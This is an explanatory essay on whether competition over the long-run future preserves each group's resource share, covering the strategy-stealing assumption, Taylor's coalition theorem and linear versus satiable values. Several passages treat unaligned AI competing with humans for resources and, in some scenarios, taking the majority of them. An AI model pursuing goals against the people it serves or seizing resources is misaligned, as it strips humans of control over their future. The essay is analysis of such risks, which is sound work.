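# Linear and resource-satiable values when competition preserves each group's share of resources

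## What does it mean for competition to preserve each group's share?

Competition is share-preserving when each group ends up with about the same share, or fraction, of all usable resources that it started with. This is a common simplification in thinking about how groups that want different things from the long-run future may one day compete for it with the help of advanced AI. One group might want as many happy lives as the universe can support, another a good life for its own members and little beyond that, and a third a universe in which torture never happens anywhere. How much of what it wants each group gets depends on its share and on how much more resources would help.

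Much of the discussion starts from a case that AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). In this case, unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what humans want) controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then go, on average, to things that humans like.

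That hope could easily fail, because a small competitor that grows faster ends up with nearly everything. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a blog essay, gives the example of an investor with $100 who mistakenly hands $50 to a rival firm. The rival then triples its money every year, while the investor only doubles the remaining $50. The investor's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 40% after one year, about 31% after two, and under 2% after ten, even though the investor gets richer every year.

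### Taylor's symmetry argument

The investor would not lose share to a rival whose methods anyone could use. Jessica Taylor formalized this idea as a theorem in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, and Christiano applied it to the case of the 99% and the 1%. Suppose the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources, like the AI, and each as effective as the AI at acquiring influence. Since all 100 contestants are equal in size and skill, each should expect a hundredth of the total, and the humans together should expect 99 hundredths.

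In the formal version, n players play a unit-sum game. Each player chooses an action, and player i receives a share sᵢ that depends on everyone's actions and possibly on x, an unknown fact about the environment. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to 1. The game is symmetric, meaning that players who swapped actions would also swap shares, so no player has a built-in advantage. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random.

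Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k greater than 1, and knows how everyone else will play. Taylor proved that it can then secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever x turns out to be. The proof is short:

1. Treat everyone outside the coalition as a single opposing coalition of m players.
2. Split the large coalition into k − 1 teams of m players each. Any players left over may do as they like.
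3. Let each team draw its actions from the same probability distribution that the opponents use, independently of the other teams.
4. The k − 1 teams and the opponents are now interchangeable, so all k of them have the same expected share, r.
5. The shares add up to 1 and none is negative, so kr ≤ 1. The opponents therefore expect at most 1/k, and the large coalition gets the rest.

With k = 100, these are the 99 groups.

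A plan that relied on 99% of humanity keeping a common secret would be fragile, because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. The teams in Taylor's plan are independent, so players need to share secret random choices only within their own team, which is no bigger than the opposing coalition.

The theorem covers only majorities, and for some of them the guarantee is smaller than their share of the players. A coalition with 60% of the players has to use k = 2, which guarantees it just half. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that no better general guarantee exists, since in some games a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players can get no more than half.

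Minorities have no comparable protection, as another of Taylor's results shows. In one game, every player names a number from 1 to 100, and those who named the most popular number divide everything equally. A coalition with 51% of the players picks a number at random and has all its members name it. Outsiders have a one in a hundred chance of guessing it, so the coalition expects at least 99% of the total and the other 49% of players expect at most 1% between them. The game is perfectly symmetric, so symmetry alone doesn't ensure that every group, including small ones, keeps its share. That also requires assuming that a majority can't or won't use its size in this way.

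### The strategy-stealing assumption

Taylor's teams can copy their opponents because everyone in the game has the same list of actions. For the real world, Christiano needed a separate premise, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. It is the assumption that whatever an unaligned AI might do to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous and gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for. Money and computing power are flexible, unlike a factory that can make only paperclips. Christiano insisted on flexibility because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run. Under the assumption, an AI gains nothing from already knowing that it wants paperclips, because most of what it would do to get paperclips eventually is what anyone would do to get resources.

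The name comes from game theory, where one can sometimes show that the second player has no guaranteed win by noting that the first player could have used the same strategy. Nothing is actually stolen, which matters for a difficulty that Taylor raised about her own theorem. Good ways of gathering resources depend on where a group is and what it has, so it can't simply repeat a rival's moves. It would have to work out from the rival's behaviour a general method for gathering resources in different circumstances, and Taylor thought it unclear how to do that. Replying to comments on his post, Christiano said that he was imagining an aligned AI that uses whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its strategy, rather than one that watches its rival and imitates it. That answers the difficulty only if the procedure works as well for an AI that is trying to keep its users' options open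 as for one with a fixed goal. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the forum where the post appeared, pressed Christiano on this point but didn't get an account that satisfied him.

### What the argument needs

In Taylor's game the total is fixed, so no player can make the shares add up to more or less than 1. Christiano thought the long-run future was roughly like this, because what anyone can eventually achieve depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can influence yet. Faster colonisation would bring in somewhat more, but present decisions shift the timetable by decades, while astronomical events take millions of millennia. Extinction is the large exception. Lukas Finnveden noted in a comment on the post that once a group can shrink the total, it can threaten to destroy value in bargaining, with unpredictable results.

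The argument also requires that useful strategies be available to people with any values. Earning money is easy to copy, since an aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one does and put the proceeds in a different bank account. Favouring collaborators who share one's values is harder to copy. It works better the more common those values are, so a majority can copy it from a minority but not the reverse. Some strategies can't be copied at all. Christiano gives the example of a parliament with obscure rules that happen to help one side, where the losers' only remedy may be to retain the option of setting up a different parliament.

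The assumption also requires AI to serve whoever directs it. Christiano considered this the most important point at which the assumption could fail. If every sufficiently smart AI inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, then building one would help only people who wanted paperclips.

Evan Hubinger (2020) argued in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* that obedience wouldn't be quite enough either. Suppose an AI told to make money finds plans as good as a random pick from the best 1 in 1,024 of all possible plans. When told to leave the world in a good state, which is harder to measure, it manages only the best 1 in 8. Hubinger measures optimisation power by how many times one would have to halve the set of possible plans, keeping the better half each time, to do as well. The AI scores ten for money and three for the state of the world. A way of building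 AI is compatible with strategy-stealing if this number varies little across the values that people might want AI to pursue. If it varies a lot, a chief executive who cares about profit, family and the world at large might still give the AI wide powers for the sake of profit, perhaps because competitors were doing the same. The executive's other values would then lose out, even though the AI had tried to do everything it was told.

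The argument rests on the assumption that AI will serve its users faithfully, which is not established because methods for aligning AI remain imperfect.

### Competing without human labour

Even if AI does serve its users, people will be slower and more expensive workers than machines. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a July 2025 talk that human values need not lose as a result. He accepted that, at the limits of technology, biological human labour will be wildly uncompetitive for almost every purpose, but he distinguished the labour from the values that direct it and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' concern directs it, and the children are what the concern is about. At present the three often coincide, as when somebody works to support themselves, but they don't have to.

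A group of humans could therefore stay in the competition without doing any of the competitive work. Its AI systems would earn the money, fight any wars, and bring back resources for the group to spend as it liked. Carlsmith found this picture strange and open to question in many ways. For the purposes of the argument, a "group" is a set of values together with the resources and labour that those values direct. The group's share does not depend on whether the labourers are human, but it might depend on what the values require, such as keeping fragile human bodies alive through a conflict. That possibility is part of the question of whether a group that needs little can hold on to its share.

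### Kept for certain, or kept on average

Taylor's theorem is about expected shares, and an expected share of 99% can describe very different futures. In one of them humans receive 99% of the universe and the AI receives 1%, with no luck involved. In another, the 100 equal contestants fight until a single winner owns everything. Each contestant wins with probability 1/100, so humans have a 99% chance of holding the whole universe and a 1% chance of holding none of it. The average is the same in both cases:

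0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%.

Symmetry is consistent with each of these futures, because it establishes only that equal contestants have equal prospects. In an example from *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a fund with a million dollars loses $100,000 to a competitor and splits the remaining $900,000 among nine smaller funds, which follow the competitor's sort of strategy. All ten funds, including the competitor, then have the same expected return. If they buy government bonds, the nine will almost certainly keep about 90% of the combined money, but if they buy lottery tickets, one of the ten may end up with nearly all of it.

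Competition can preserve a group's share with certainty or only on average, and the difference between these two readings depends on how many separate contests decide the outcome. If the universe were divided into 10,000 equal parcels, and the AI had an independent 1% chance of winning each, its final share would have a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point, so it would almost certainly end up with close to 1%. If a single war decided everything, the AI would have a 1% chance of getting it all and would otherwise get nothing. Under some values, a 1% chance of everything is exactly as good as a certain 1%, while under others the two are very different, so "share-preserving" has to cover both readings until it is clear whose values are in question.

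### How far to trust the assumption

Christiano thought the assumption was plausible enough to use as a default while looking for cases where it fails, though he did not treat it as strictly true. He conceded that there is no clean argument for it and listed eleven ways it could fail. He also allowed that someone who found enough of these cases might stop using it as a default.

Readers were more doubtful. In a poll attached to the post, 23 of them estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. The median was 28%, and only four went above 50%. These were volunteers on a forum, so the figure is only a rough guide to opinion, and some of the doubt may be about whether anyone will solve alignment. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah kept that issue separate. If humans had solved alignment, held 99% of the resources and weren't fighting among themselves,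 Shah thought they would probably keep at least 99%. He was less sure how the world would reach that position, because in the futures that worried him most, nobody solves alignment and unaligned AIs take the majority. That seems the right way to use the assumption, as a claim about what would happen under conditions that may well not hold.

Even if competition preserves each group's share of resources, a group may not get an acceptable outcome. In the discussion, Christiano explained that he wanted the assumption for arguments of the form "under a strategy-stealing assumption, this AI would result in an OK outcome". Wei Dai objected that this combines two claims, and suggested giving them different names. The first, which is the assumption as stated, is that a group can capture about as much flexible influence as a rival of its size. The second is that, given the universe and the group's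 own values, this much influence is enough for an acceptable outcome. The difference is easy to miss when humans have 99% of everything. A group with 1% might keep all its initial influence, but what it wants could require a tiny fraction of that influence or a hundred times as much, or could depend on what the owners of the other 99% decide to do.

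## What makes a value linear, satiable or dependent on the state of the whole world?

How much a group can achieve with its share depends on two features of its values. The first is how value grows with resources. It may be linear, so that twice the resources are always twice as good, or satiable, so that more resources add value only up to some limit. The second is whose resources count. Some groups care only about what happens with their own resources, while others care just as much about what everybody else does with theirs.

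People often run the two together by assuming that selfish wants have a limit and altruistic ones don't. But each feature can vary without the other, which gives four combinations:

| | Only the group's own resources count | Everyone's resources count |
|---|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion | An angler wants to catch as many fish as possible. A dynasty wants as many descendants as the universe can support. | A campaigner wants as many children as possible to get vaccines, whoever pays. A movement wants as many happy lives as possible in the universe, whoever creates them. |
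| Value grows up to a limit | A couple want a comfortable house and a pension. A community wants to live well around the Sun for as long as it shines. | A doctor wants polio gone from every country. A movement wants a universe in which nobody is ever tortured. |

The angler's want is selfish and has no limit, whereas the doctor's is altruistic and may one day be completely satisfied.

### The formulas

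A value function assigns each outcome a number based on how good it is by a group's values. Here the numbers run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best feasible outcome. In the formulas below, r is the amount of resources devoted to the use the group favours, and v is the resulting value.

A linear value has the formula

v(r) = c·r.

Each unit of resources adds the same value, c, however much there is already. If T is the total of all usable resources, c is 1/T, and the value of an outcome is the fraction of T that goes to the favoured use.

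A value that levels off abruptly has the formula

v(r) = min(r/R, 1),

which means whichever is smaller, r/R or 1. Value rises in a straight line until r reaches R, the satiation point, and then stays at 1. If the couple need $1 million for their house and pension, $500,000 gets them half of what they want, and $10 million is no better than $1 million.

Value can also tail off gradually, as in

v(r) = r/(r + k).

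Here k is the amount of resources that takes the group halfway to its limit. Nine times k takes it to 90%, and 99 times k to 99%. The curve never reaches 1, so giving the best feasible outcome a score of exactly 1 requires dividing by the curve's height at T. This makes almost no difference if T is much larger than k. Values with either of these shapes are resource-satiable when a bounded amount of the available resources satisfies them fully or almost fully.

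When everyone's resources count toward a value, r includes what strangers contribute. For example, the campaigner gains when someone else pays for a vaccine, but the angler gains nothing from another angler's catch.

A global-condition value has no r in it at all:

v = 1 if the whole world meets the condition, and v = 0 otherwise.

A group that wants a universe without torture gets 0 if anyone is tortured on even one planet, however many other planets the group owns. Some values about the whole world are less strict. Somebody who wants a dying language to have 10,000 speakers might think 5,000 is half as good. The cut-off formula fits this preference if r counts everything anyone does to keep the language alive.

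### What the numbers mean

In *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 Forethought essay about how hard it is to reach a future that is nearly as good as possible, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill use gambles to define how good a future is. They assign 0 to extinction and 1 to a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future has a value of 0.3 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A future worse than extinction has a negative value. The method works only for views that can rank every pair of gambles and that obey the usual axioms of expected utility theory, which some reasonable moral views don't do.

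On this definition, the shape of a value function determines which gambles are worth taking. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AI systems to treat extra resources as less and less useful, gives the example of choosing $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Under a linear value, the gamble is better because it pays $50 on average. Under the smooth curve with k at $100, the certain $40 is better because it scores 0.29 and the gamble scores 0.25.

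### Satiation is relative to what is available

If k is $1,000 instead of $100, the gamble is again the better choice, with a value of 0.045 against 0.038. It is better whenever k is above $200. The formula is the same in each case, but any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, which here means short compared with k. Somebody who needs thousands of dollars should therefore treat small sums almost as if every dollar were equally useful.

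Whether a value is satiable therefore depends partly on how many resources exist. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that cosmologists began to realise around the 1920s that the affectable universe, the part that a civilisation from Earth could ever reach or influence, is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Consider somebody in 1900 who wanted flourishing life around every star in the Milky Way. As far as anyone knew, there was little beyond the Milky Way, and every additional star brought the goal closer by the same amount, so the value would have looked linear. With about 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, the same person could be completely satisfied with one 20-billionth of it.

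The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised a related possibility in Toby Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium*, a written online discussion in March 2025. Value might have diminishing returns at every level of resources and still level off so high that some feasible futures are many orders of magnitude better than the default. If k were a hundred times the resources humanity could ever use, half of the usable resources would achieve 50.2% of the feasible value, so value would be practically linear in resources.

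MacAskill agreed in principle, but thought that people believe in an upper limit because of common-sense intuitions, which would put the limit very low by cosmic standards. He asked participants to imagine a "Common-sense Eutopia", in which a very large population lives extremely well, war is over and the Earth is a natural paradise again, but nobody ever leaves the Solar System and everything ends in about five billion years. If value has the kind of limit those intuitions support, MacAskill would put this future more than halfway to it. In the smooth formula, k would then be less than one solar system's worth of resources, and ten solar systems would take a group past 90% of the limit. The affectable universe contains about 10²² stars.

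*Can the AI be satisfied*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that one insatiable want among many satiable ones makes the whole set insatiable. The set may still be easy to satisfy almost completely. Suppose one solar system's resources fully satisfy 90% of what somebody wants, and the other 10% is linear in resources. One solar system then gives them just over 90% of what they want, even though they could still use every remaining star.

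### Unbounded and bounded views of the future

Moorhouse and MacAskill classify moral views about how good the future is by whether value has an upper limit and, if so, what the limit applies to. Unbounded views set no limit, universe-bounded views limit the value of the universe as a whole, and difference-making bounded views limit the value of the difference humanity makes to the universe. They compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On a difference-making view, only what happens inside the bubble matters, however many other bubbles there are.

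A difference-making view counts the resources of every human group but not those of aliens. If one group has already brought humanity close to the limit, another group with the same view has little left to achieve, whatever share it controls.

Among unbounded views, Moorhouse and MacAskill take linear ones most seriously. They set aside views on which value grows faster than resources, partly because these would justify a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly sooner. The standard example of a linear view is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. If the universe is divided into large enough parcels, each parcel adds to the total independently of the others. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way, with nothing of value in any other galaxy, would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of the feasible value.

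On a linear view, value depends on how resources are used as well as how many there are, because their use determines the constant c. Some arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best outcome repeats it as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this arrangement might be as large as a planet, or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer running a brief experience of bliss. They expect most other uses of resources to produce far less value per unit. A group that controls half of all resources, but gets only a tenth of the possible value from each unit, achieves a twentieth of the most value possible on its own view.

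### The objection from extreme gambles

Linear views can favour a gamble that almost certainly kills everyone, which many people find hard to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the certainty of a wonderful civilisation that stays in the Solar System with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. A near-best future has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, so on a linear view the gamble is worth at least 0.000009 of the best feasible future. The civilisation around a single star is worth about 1/10²² of that future, if every star could support something as good. The gamble is therefore roughly 10¹⁷ times better.

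Linear values run into trouble even without the tiny probabilities that cause problems in many areas of decision theory. In the symposium, MacAskill gave an example. Suppose the choice is between Common-sense Eutopia for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of a version 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. On a linear value, the gamble is twice as good as the certain future, because a tenth of 20 is 2. On the smooth curve with k at one solar system, the certain future scores 0.5 and the gamble less than 0.1. MacAskill considered the linear ranking the most serious problem for classical utilitarianism, though he added that views with diminishing value have severe problems too and that he had no positive view he was excited about.

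A defender of linear value has a partial reply. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that a view about which outcomes are better doesn't by itself determine what anyone should do. Somebody could believe that the gamble has more value and also that it is wrong to bet other people's lives in this way. They wouldn't have to recommend the gamble, but they would still rank it higher, which is strange in itself.

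Mogensen suggested a more technical reason to believe that value is bounded. The most natural way to extend expected utility theory to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes requires utility to be bounded. MacAskill agreed. But the bound could be far beyond anything humanity could reach, so the argument gives no reason to think that value levels off at a solar system, a galaxy or any other amount of resources within reach.

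### Why a limit on the universe's value changes little

On a universe-bounded view, the universe as a whole can only be so good. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this limit makes almost no difference in practice, because the universe is so much larger than anything humanity can affect. If they are right, the view does little to avoid these gambles, even though the limit seems to make a very large civilisation only somewhat better than a large one.

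Suppose the value of the whole universe follows the smooth curve, with k equal to 1% of the affectable universe. If nothing of value existed anywhere else, this would be a very satiable value. But the philosophers Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, infer from the observed flatness of space that the universe is at least 154 times as large as the part humanity could reach. Suppose the other 153 parts are already as full of good things as this one could ever be. The results are very different:

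| Fraction of the affectable universe that humanity uses well | Feasible value achieved, if there is nothing of value elsewhere | Feasible value achieved, with 153 full regions elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 1.01% |
| 10% | 91.8% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 99.0% | 50.2% |

With the other regions in place, the universe is at 99.99% of its limit before humanity does anything. Humanity can add less than a millionth of the limit, and that small addition is the whole difference between the worst and the best it can do. The curve is almost perfectly linear over such a short stretch, so the value ranks humanity's gambles as any linear value would. This again makes extreme gambles worth taking.

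The argument needs a smooth curve. If value instead stops rising abruptly at a satiation point, the rest of the universe may already have passed that point, in which case nothing humans do matters. But nobody knows how much good there is elsewhere, and averaging over many possible amounts makes the curve smooth.

It also needs other regions to contain a great deal of value. If they held only 1% as much value as the affectable universe could, then using half of the affectable universe would achieve 62% of the feasible value, so the value in question would be neither satiable nor really linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a universe as large as cosmology suggests very probably contains a vast number of alien civilisations, but Tarsney and Thomas describe such civilisations as entirely speculative.

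### Tarsney and Thomas on large worlds

Tarsney and Thomas proved a more general version of the result. A theory is additive if the value of a world is the sum of separate contributions from each individual in it. Total utilitarianism is additive, but average utilitarianism is not. It ranks worlds by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so the effect of adding one person depends on how well off everyone else is.

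Tarsney and Thomas's proof concerns the background population, roughly all the people and animals that will have existed whatever one chooses. As this population grows, many non-additive theories come to rank the available options in the same order as some additive theory. Average utilitarianism comes to agree with critical-level utilitarianism, on which each new life counts for its wellbeing minus a fixed amount, in this case the average wellbeing of the background population. Several theories that give weight to equality come to agree with theories that add up everyone's wellbeing but give extra weight to the worse off. A few theories don't come to agree with any additive theory, and Tarsney and Thomas discuss one that leads to bizarre results.

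An example adapted from theirs shows how this happens. Suppose there are ten billion people with a wellbeing of 1 each. The first option raises them all to 2, and the second leaves them as they are but creates a trillion new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, average wellbeing is 2 under the first option and just under 1.5 under the second, and no number of new people at 1.5 could change the order. Now add ten trillion animals with a wellbeing of 0. The average is then about 0.002 under the first option and 0.14 under the second, so an average utilitarian prefers the second because it creates so many people.

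In the 2020 version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas estimated how strong the effect could be by comparing two benefits. One was avoiding a catastrophe, which would allow 10¹⁷ future people to exist with an average wellbeing of 2. The other was raising the wellbeing of ten billion living people from 1 to 1.5. Under average utilitarianism with no background population, avoiding the catastrophe is about twice as valuable. With a background population of 10¹³ at an average wellbeing of 0, it is about 4,000 times as valuable. With 10²⁰, the equivalent of a thousand other civilisations of the same size, it is just under 40 million times as valuable. Critical-level utilitarianism gives a ratio of exactly 40 million.

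The size of the real background population depends mostly on whether there is life elsewhere. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived on Earth since the extinction of the dinosaurs. That is far more than the present human population, and somewhat more than the 10¹⁷ people who would live if humanity stayed at its current size for another billion years. But it is tiny compared with the 10⁵² lives that, on one estimate they cite, a civilisation of digital minds spread across space could support. In a competition over the whole affectable universe, then, the Earth's past animals are too few to make a non-additive theory behave additively, and only large populations elsewhere could do so.

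### One being whose wellbeing has no limit

Average utilitarianism can be linear in resources even without a background population. It seems satiable, because once everyone is as happy as possible, adding equally happy people doesn't raise the average. A participant in the symposium used it as an example of a view that isn't linear. MacAskill replied that it is approximately linear if at least one possible individual's wellbeing is approximately linear in resources. He imagined giving all resources to this individual, whom he called "Mr Utility Monster".

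Suppose N people ever live, their total wellbeing is W, and r units of resources would raise one person's wellbeing by c·r. The average would then be (W + c·r)/N. Dividing by N makes the slope much smaller, but the average is still linear in r, so doubling r doubles the gain in average wellbeing.

Mogensen doubted that this was a useful way to think about it. If the population is fixed and people have more to spend, each addition should help less than the last. MacAskill accepted this for current technology, but thought it might not hold for future technology. If people could extend their lives indefinitely, and wellbeing were proportional to the number of happy years lived, then somebody with twice the resources might live twice as long and be twice as well off. Digital minds are another possibility. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses minds that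 could have far stronger claims to resources than any human.

Average utilitarianism is therefore satiable only if there is a limit to how good a single life can be and the background population isn't too large. Someone who thinks a life of a million happy years is hardly better than one of a thousand can easily accept the first condition. Whether the second holds depends on facts about the universe, not on one's view of wellbeing.

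### Limiting the difference that humanity makes

Difference-making bounded views avoid these difficulties, because nothing outside humanity's bubble affects humanity's position on the curve. If the limit is low enough, a civilisation could achieve most of the feasible value using a tiny fraction of the affectable universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill still think these views have major problems.

The main problem with valuing only the difference humanity makes, up to a satiation point, is that this view can favour a policy that makes the universe's prospects worse. Suppose aliens have produced either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability. Humanity can follow a steady policy, which adds 10 units in either case, or a variable policy, which adds 21 units if the aliens produced nothing and 1 unit if they produced 10. The steady policy gives the universe an even chance of ending up with 10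 or 20 units. The variable policy gives it an even chance of 11 or 21, which is plainly better. But if the view's satiation point is 10 units, the steady policy always scores 1, while the variable policy scores either 1 or 0.1, an average of only 0.55. The view violates stochastic dominance, the principle that a gamble is better if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a greater chance of reaching some.

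Tarsney and Thomas raise similar objections to people who would ignore the background by counting only their own causal future, meaning the places and times they can still affect. It is a strange reason for an action, they argue, that it improves the part of the world ahead of the agent while making the world as a whole worse. They also describe a case in which two average utilitarians who think this way work against each other:

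1. Alice, who acts first, must create either one person with a wellbeing of 0, who will be gone before Bob acts, or one person with a wellbeing of −1, who will live later.
2. Bob must then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.
3. If Alice creates the person at 0, Bob ignores that person as past and creates the one person at 6. The average in Alice's future is 3.
4. If Alice creates the person at −1, Bob has to count that person, and now gets a better average from the three people at 5. The average in Alice's future is 3.5.

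So Alice creates the miserable person only to influence Bob. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 in Alice's future and 5 in Bob's. Although they have the same moral theory and perfect information, they end up with an outcome that both consider worse.

Moorhouse and MacAskill have further doubts about these views, and the doubts differ depending on whether a view limits the value of goods and bads separately or limits only the balance between them. They conclude that few plausible moral views make a near-best future easy to reach.

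These objections apply to theories of how good the universe is. They are much weaker against a community that wants to live well around the Sun and has no opinion about the rest of the universe. Such a community isn't ranking universes, so it can consistently prefer a guaranteed home to a gamble that would improve the universe on average. The arguments for linearity are strongest for groups that want to do as much good as possible, whoever benefits. A group with more personal aims may be just as satiable as it appears.

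## How much of what it wants does each kind of value get from a fixed share?

If three groups each control 1% of the affectable universe, each has 200 million galaxies, based on Moorhouse and MacAskill's figure of 20 billion. The first group wants as many happy lives as possible, so its value is linear. The second wants its own members to live well, for which one galaxy is enough. The third wants a universe in which nobody is ever tortured.

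If the linear group uses its galaxies as well as anyone could, it achieves 0.01 of the value of its best feasible outcome (200 million out of 20 billion). Its score is exactly 0.01 if the other 99% of the universe contains nothing it cares about. Other groups will probably create some happy lives for their own reasons, which would raise the score, or some miserable ones, which would lower it.

The satiable group holds 200 million times what it needs, so it scores 1. If its value leveled off gradually instead of stopping abruptly at one galaxy, it would score 0.999999995 on the smooth curve with k at one galaxy.

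The anti-torture group's score depends on what happens in the other 19.8 billion galaxies as well as in its own 200 million. Some conditions on the whole world are easier for a small group to secure than an absence of torture.

A galaxy is a generous allowance for most satiable wants, but some groups might need far more. Under the cut-off formula, 200 million galaxies are worth the following to groups with different satiation points:

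| Galaxies needed to satisfy the group fully | Value it gets from a 1% share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 200 million | 1 |
| 400 million | 0.5 |
| 2 billion | 0.1 |
| 20 billion | 0.01 |

The last row is the linear group again, since a group that values every galaxy equally needs all of them. A group that needs 2 billion galaxies, a tenth of the universe, is satiable in principle. But with a 1% share it gets only a tenth of what it wants, and each extra galaxy helps it as much as the one before until its share reaches 10%. A satiation point therefore helps a group with a fixed share only if the point is low compared with that share.

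### A certain 1% or a 1% chance of everything

If competition preserves each group's share only on average, 100 equal groups might fight a war in which the winner takes all 20 billion galaxies.

The linear group is indifferent between this war and a guaranteed 1% share, because the guarantee scores 0.01 and the war scores 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. The satiable group strongly prefers the guarantee, which scores 1, to the war, which scores 0.01. Under the cut-off formula, it would give up its chance of winning the war for as little as a guaranteed hundredth of one galaxy, whereas the linear group would require the full 200 million galaxies.

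Most people seem to be more like the satiable group. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that people's desire for wealth falls off fairly quickly as they get richer, and they think the same is true of power. Most people would much rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of none, even though the average number of lives is the same. Because nobody yet knows who will create advanced AI, or where, Bostrom and his co-authors think almost everyone would benefit from something like an insurance scheme that redistributed some of the gains. They also want individuals to keep a guaranteed degree of control over their own lives.

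Upheaval could reshuffle wealth in two ways. It might work like a lottery in which people who start with more hold more tickets, or as if everyone drew a name from an urn and took over that person's possessions. Only the lottery preserves shares on average. With the urn, everyone can expect the average holding, so the poor expect to gain and the rich expect to lose. People who dislike risk can protect themselves against a lottery by spreading their investments, but this may not work if the upheaval is so drastic that contracts and property rights break down.

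The anti-torture group may prefer the war. Suppose each of the other 99 groups independently has a 95% chance of never torturing anyone in whatever territory it controls. If every group keeps its 1%, the probability that all 99 refrain is 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.6%. If one group wins everything, there is a 1% chance that the winner is the anti-torture group and a 99% chance that it is another group, which has a 95% chance of refraining. The total probability of no torture is then about 95%. Almost all of this improvement comes from having one potential torturer instead of 99, and very little comes from the anti-torture group's own chance of winning.

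The preference could reverse if rulers with neighbours behaved better than a ruler with none. If each of the 99 groups was certain to refrain while the others were watching, a fixed division would be safer than the war because it would carry no risk.

The satiable group doesn't need a guaranteed share. If many separate contests decide who gets what, and the prize in each is at least a galaxy, the group has to win only once. With an independent 1% chance in each contest, its chance of winning at least one is about 10% in 10 contests, 63% in 100, and over 99% in 500. Competition that preserves shares only on average is therefore dangerous for the satiable group mainly when a few large contests decide everything.

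### Lotteries to concentrate influence

Groups might choose to gamble their shares. Christiano suggested lotteries to address a possible weakness of human coalitions. AIs that know exactly what they want may find it easy to agree on an explicit compromise and work together very efficiently. Humans who want to keep their options open may find this harder, because they have to agree on how to govern whatever they produce together. If they put their influence into a lottery instead, the winner can use all of it without consulting the others.

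The linear group loses nothing on average by entering a fair lottery of this kind, although a long series of gambles would raise other problems. For the satiable group, a plain lottery among 100 equal groups would cut its average score from 1 to 0.01. But Christiano also described a gentler version, in which people collect the resources first and hold the draw later. Before the draw, they can become wiser and bargain about what to do with the universe while no one knows who will win.

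An agreement to share a tiny part of the universe would be enough to protect the satiable group. Suppose all 100 groups agree that the winner will give each of the 99 losers one galaxy and keep the rest, which is more than 99.999999% of the universe. The satiable group is then sure to get what it needs. A linear group that signs has a 1% chance of giving away 99 galaxies and a 99% chance of receiving one, so on average it neither gains nor loses.

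The agreement has value only if the winner honours it after acquiring nearly all the power. Christiano thought such procedures would work much better among people who expect to have similar preferences, or who trust one another to behave decently. A participant could demand concessions from everyone else by threatening to do something terrible after winning.

### When competition wastes resources

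So far the groups have been dividing a fixed total of resources. But competition might make that total much smaller, even if a group keeps exactly 1% of it.

The best-known account of how this could happen is *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson. In Hanson's model, colonists send small craft called seeds to "oases" such as stars. A seed that survives the journey founds a colony, which uses local resources to grow and then launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled stars, so each star goes to whoever gets there first. The first colonists may have different aims, but colonies that stop to build something lasting fall behind, and after enough generations the frontier belongs to the descendants of those who kept moving as fast as they could.

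Life at the frontier is extremely wasteful. Colonies grow enormously, but most of their seeds are lost on the way, and on average only one from each oasis survives to found another colony. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

A simpler model shows how a race can waste resources without changing anyone's share. Suppose two groups compete for unclaimed territory worth V. They spend amounts x and y out of what they already own, and divide the territory in proportion to their spending. The group that spends x has a net gain of

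xV/(x + y) − x.

The group will keep increasing its spending x until one more unit brings in only one more unit's worth of territory, which happens when yV/(x + y)² = 1. The other group faces the same choice, so x = y = V/4. They split the territory evenly, as they could have done without spending anything, and together they waste resources worth half of it. The waste grows with the number of groups, since n equal groups spend a fraction (n − 1)/n of the territory's value, which is 99% for 100 groups.

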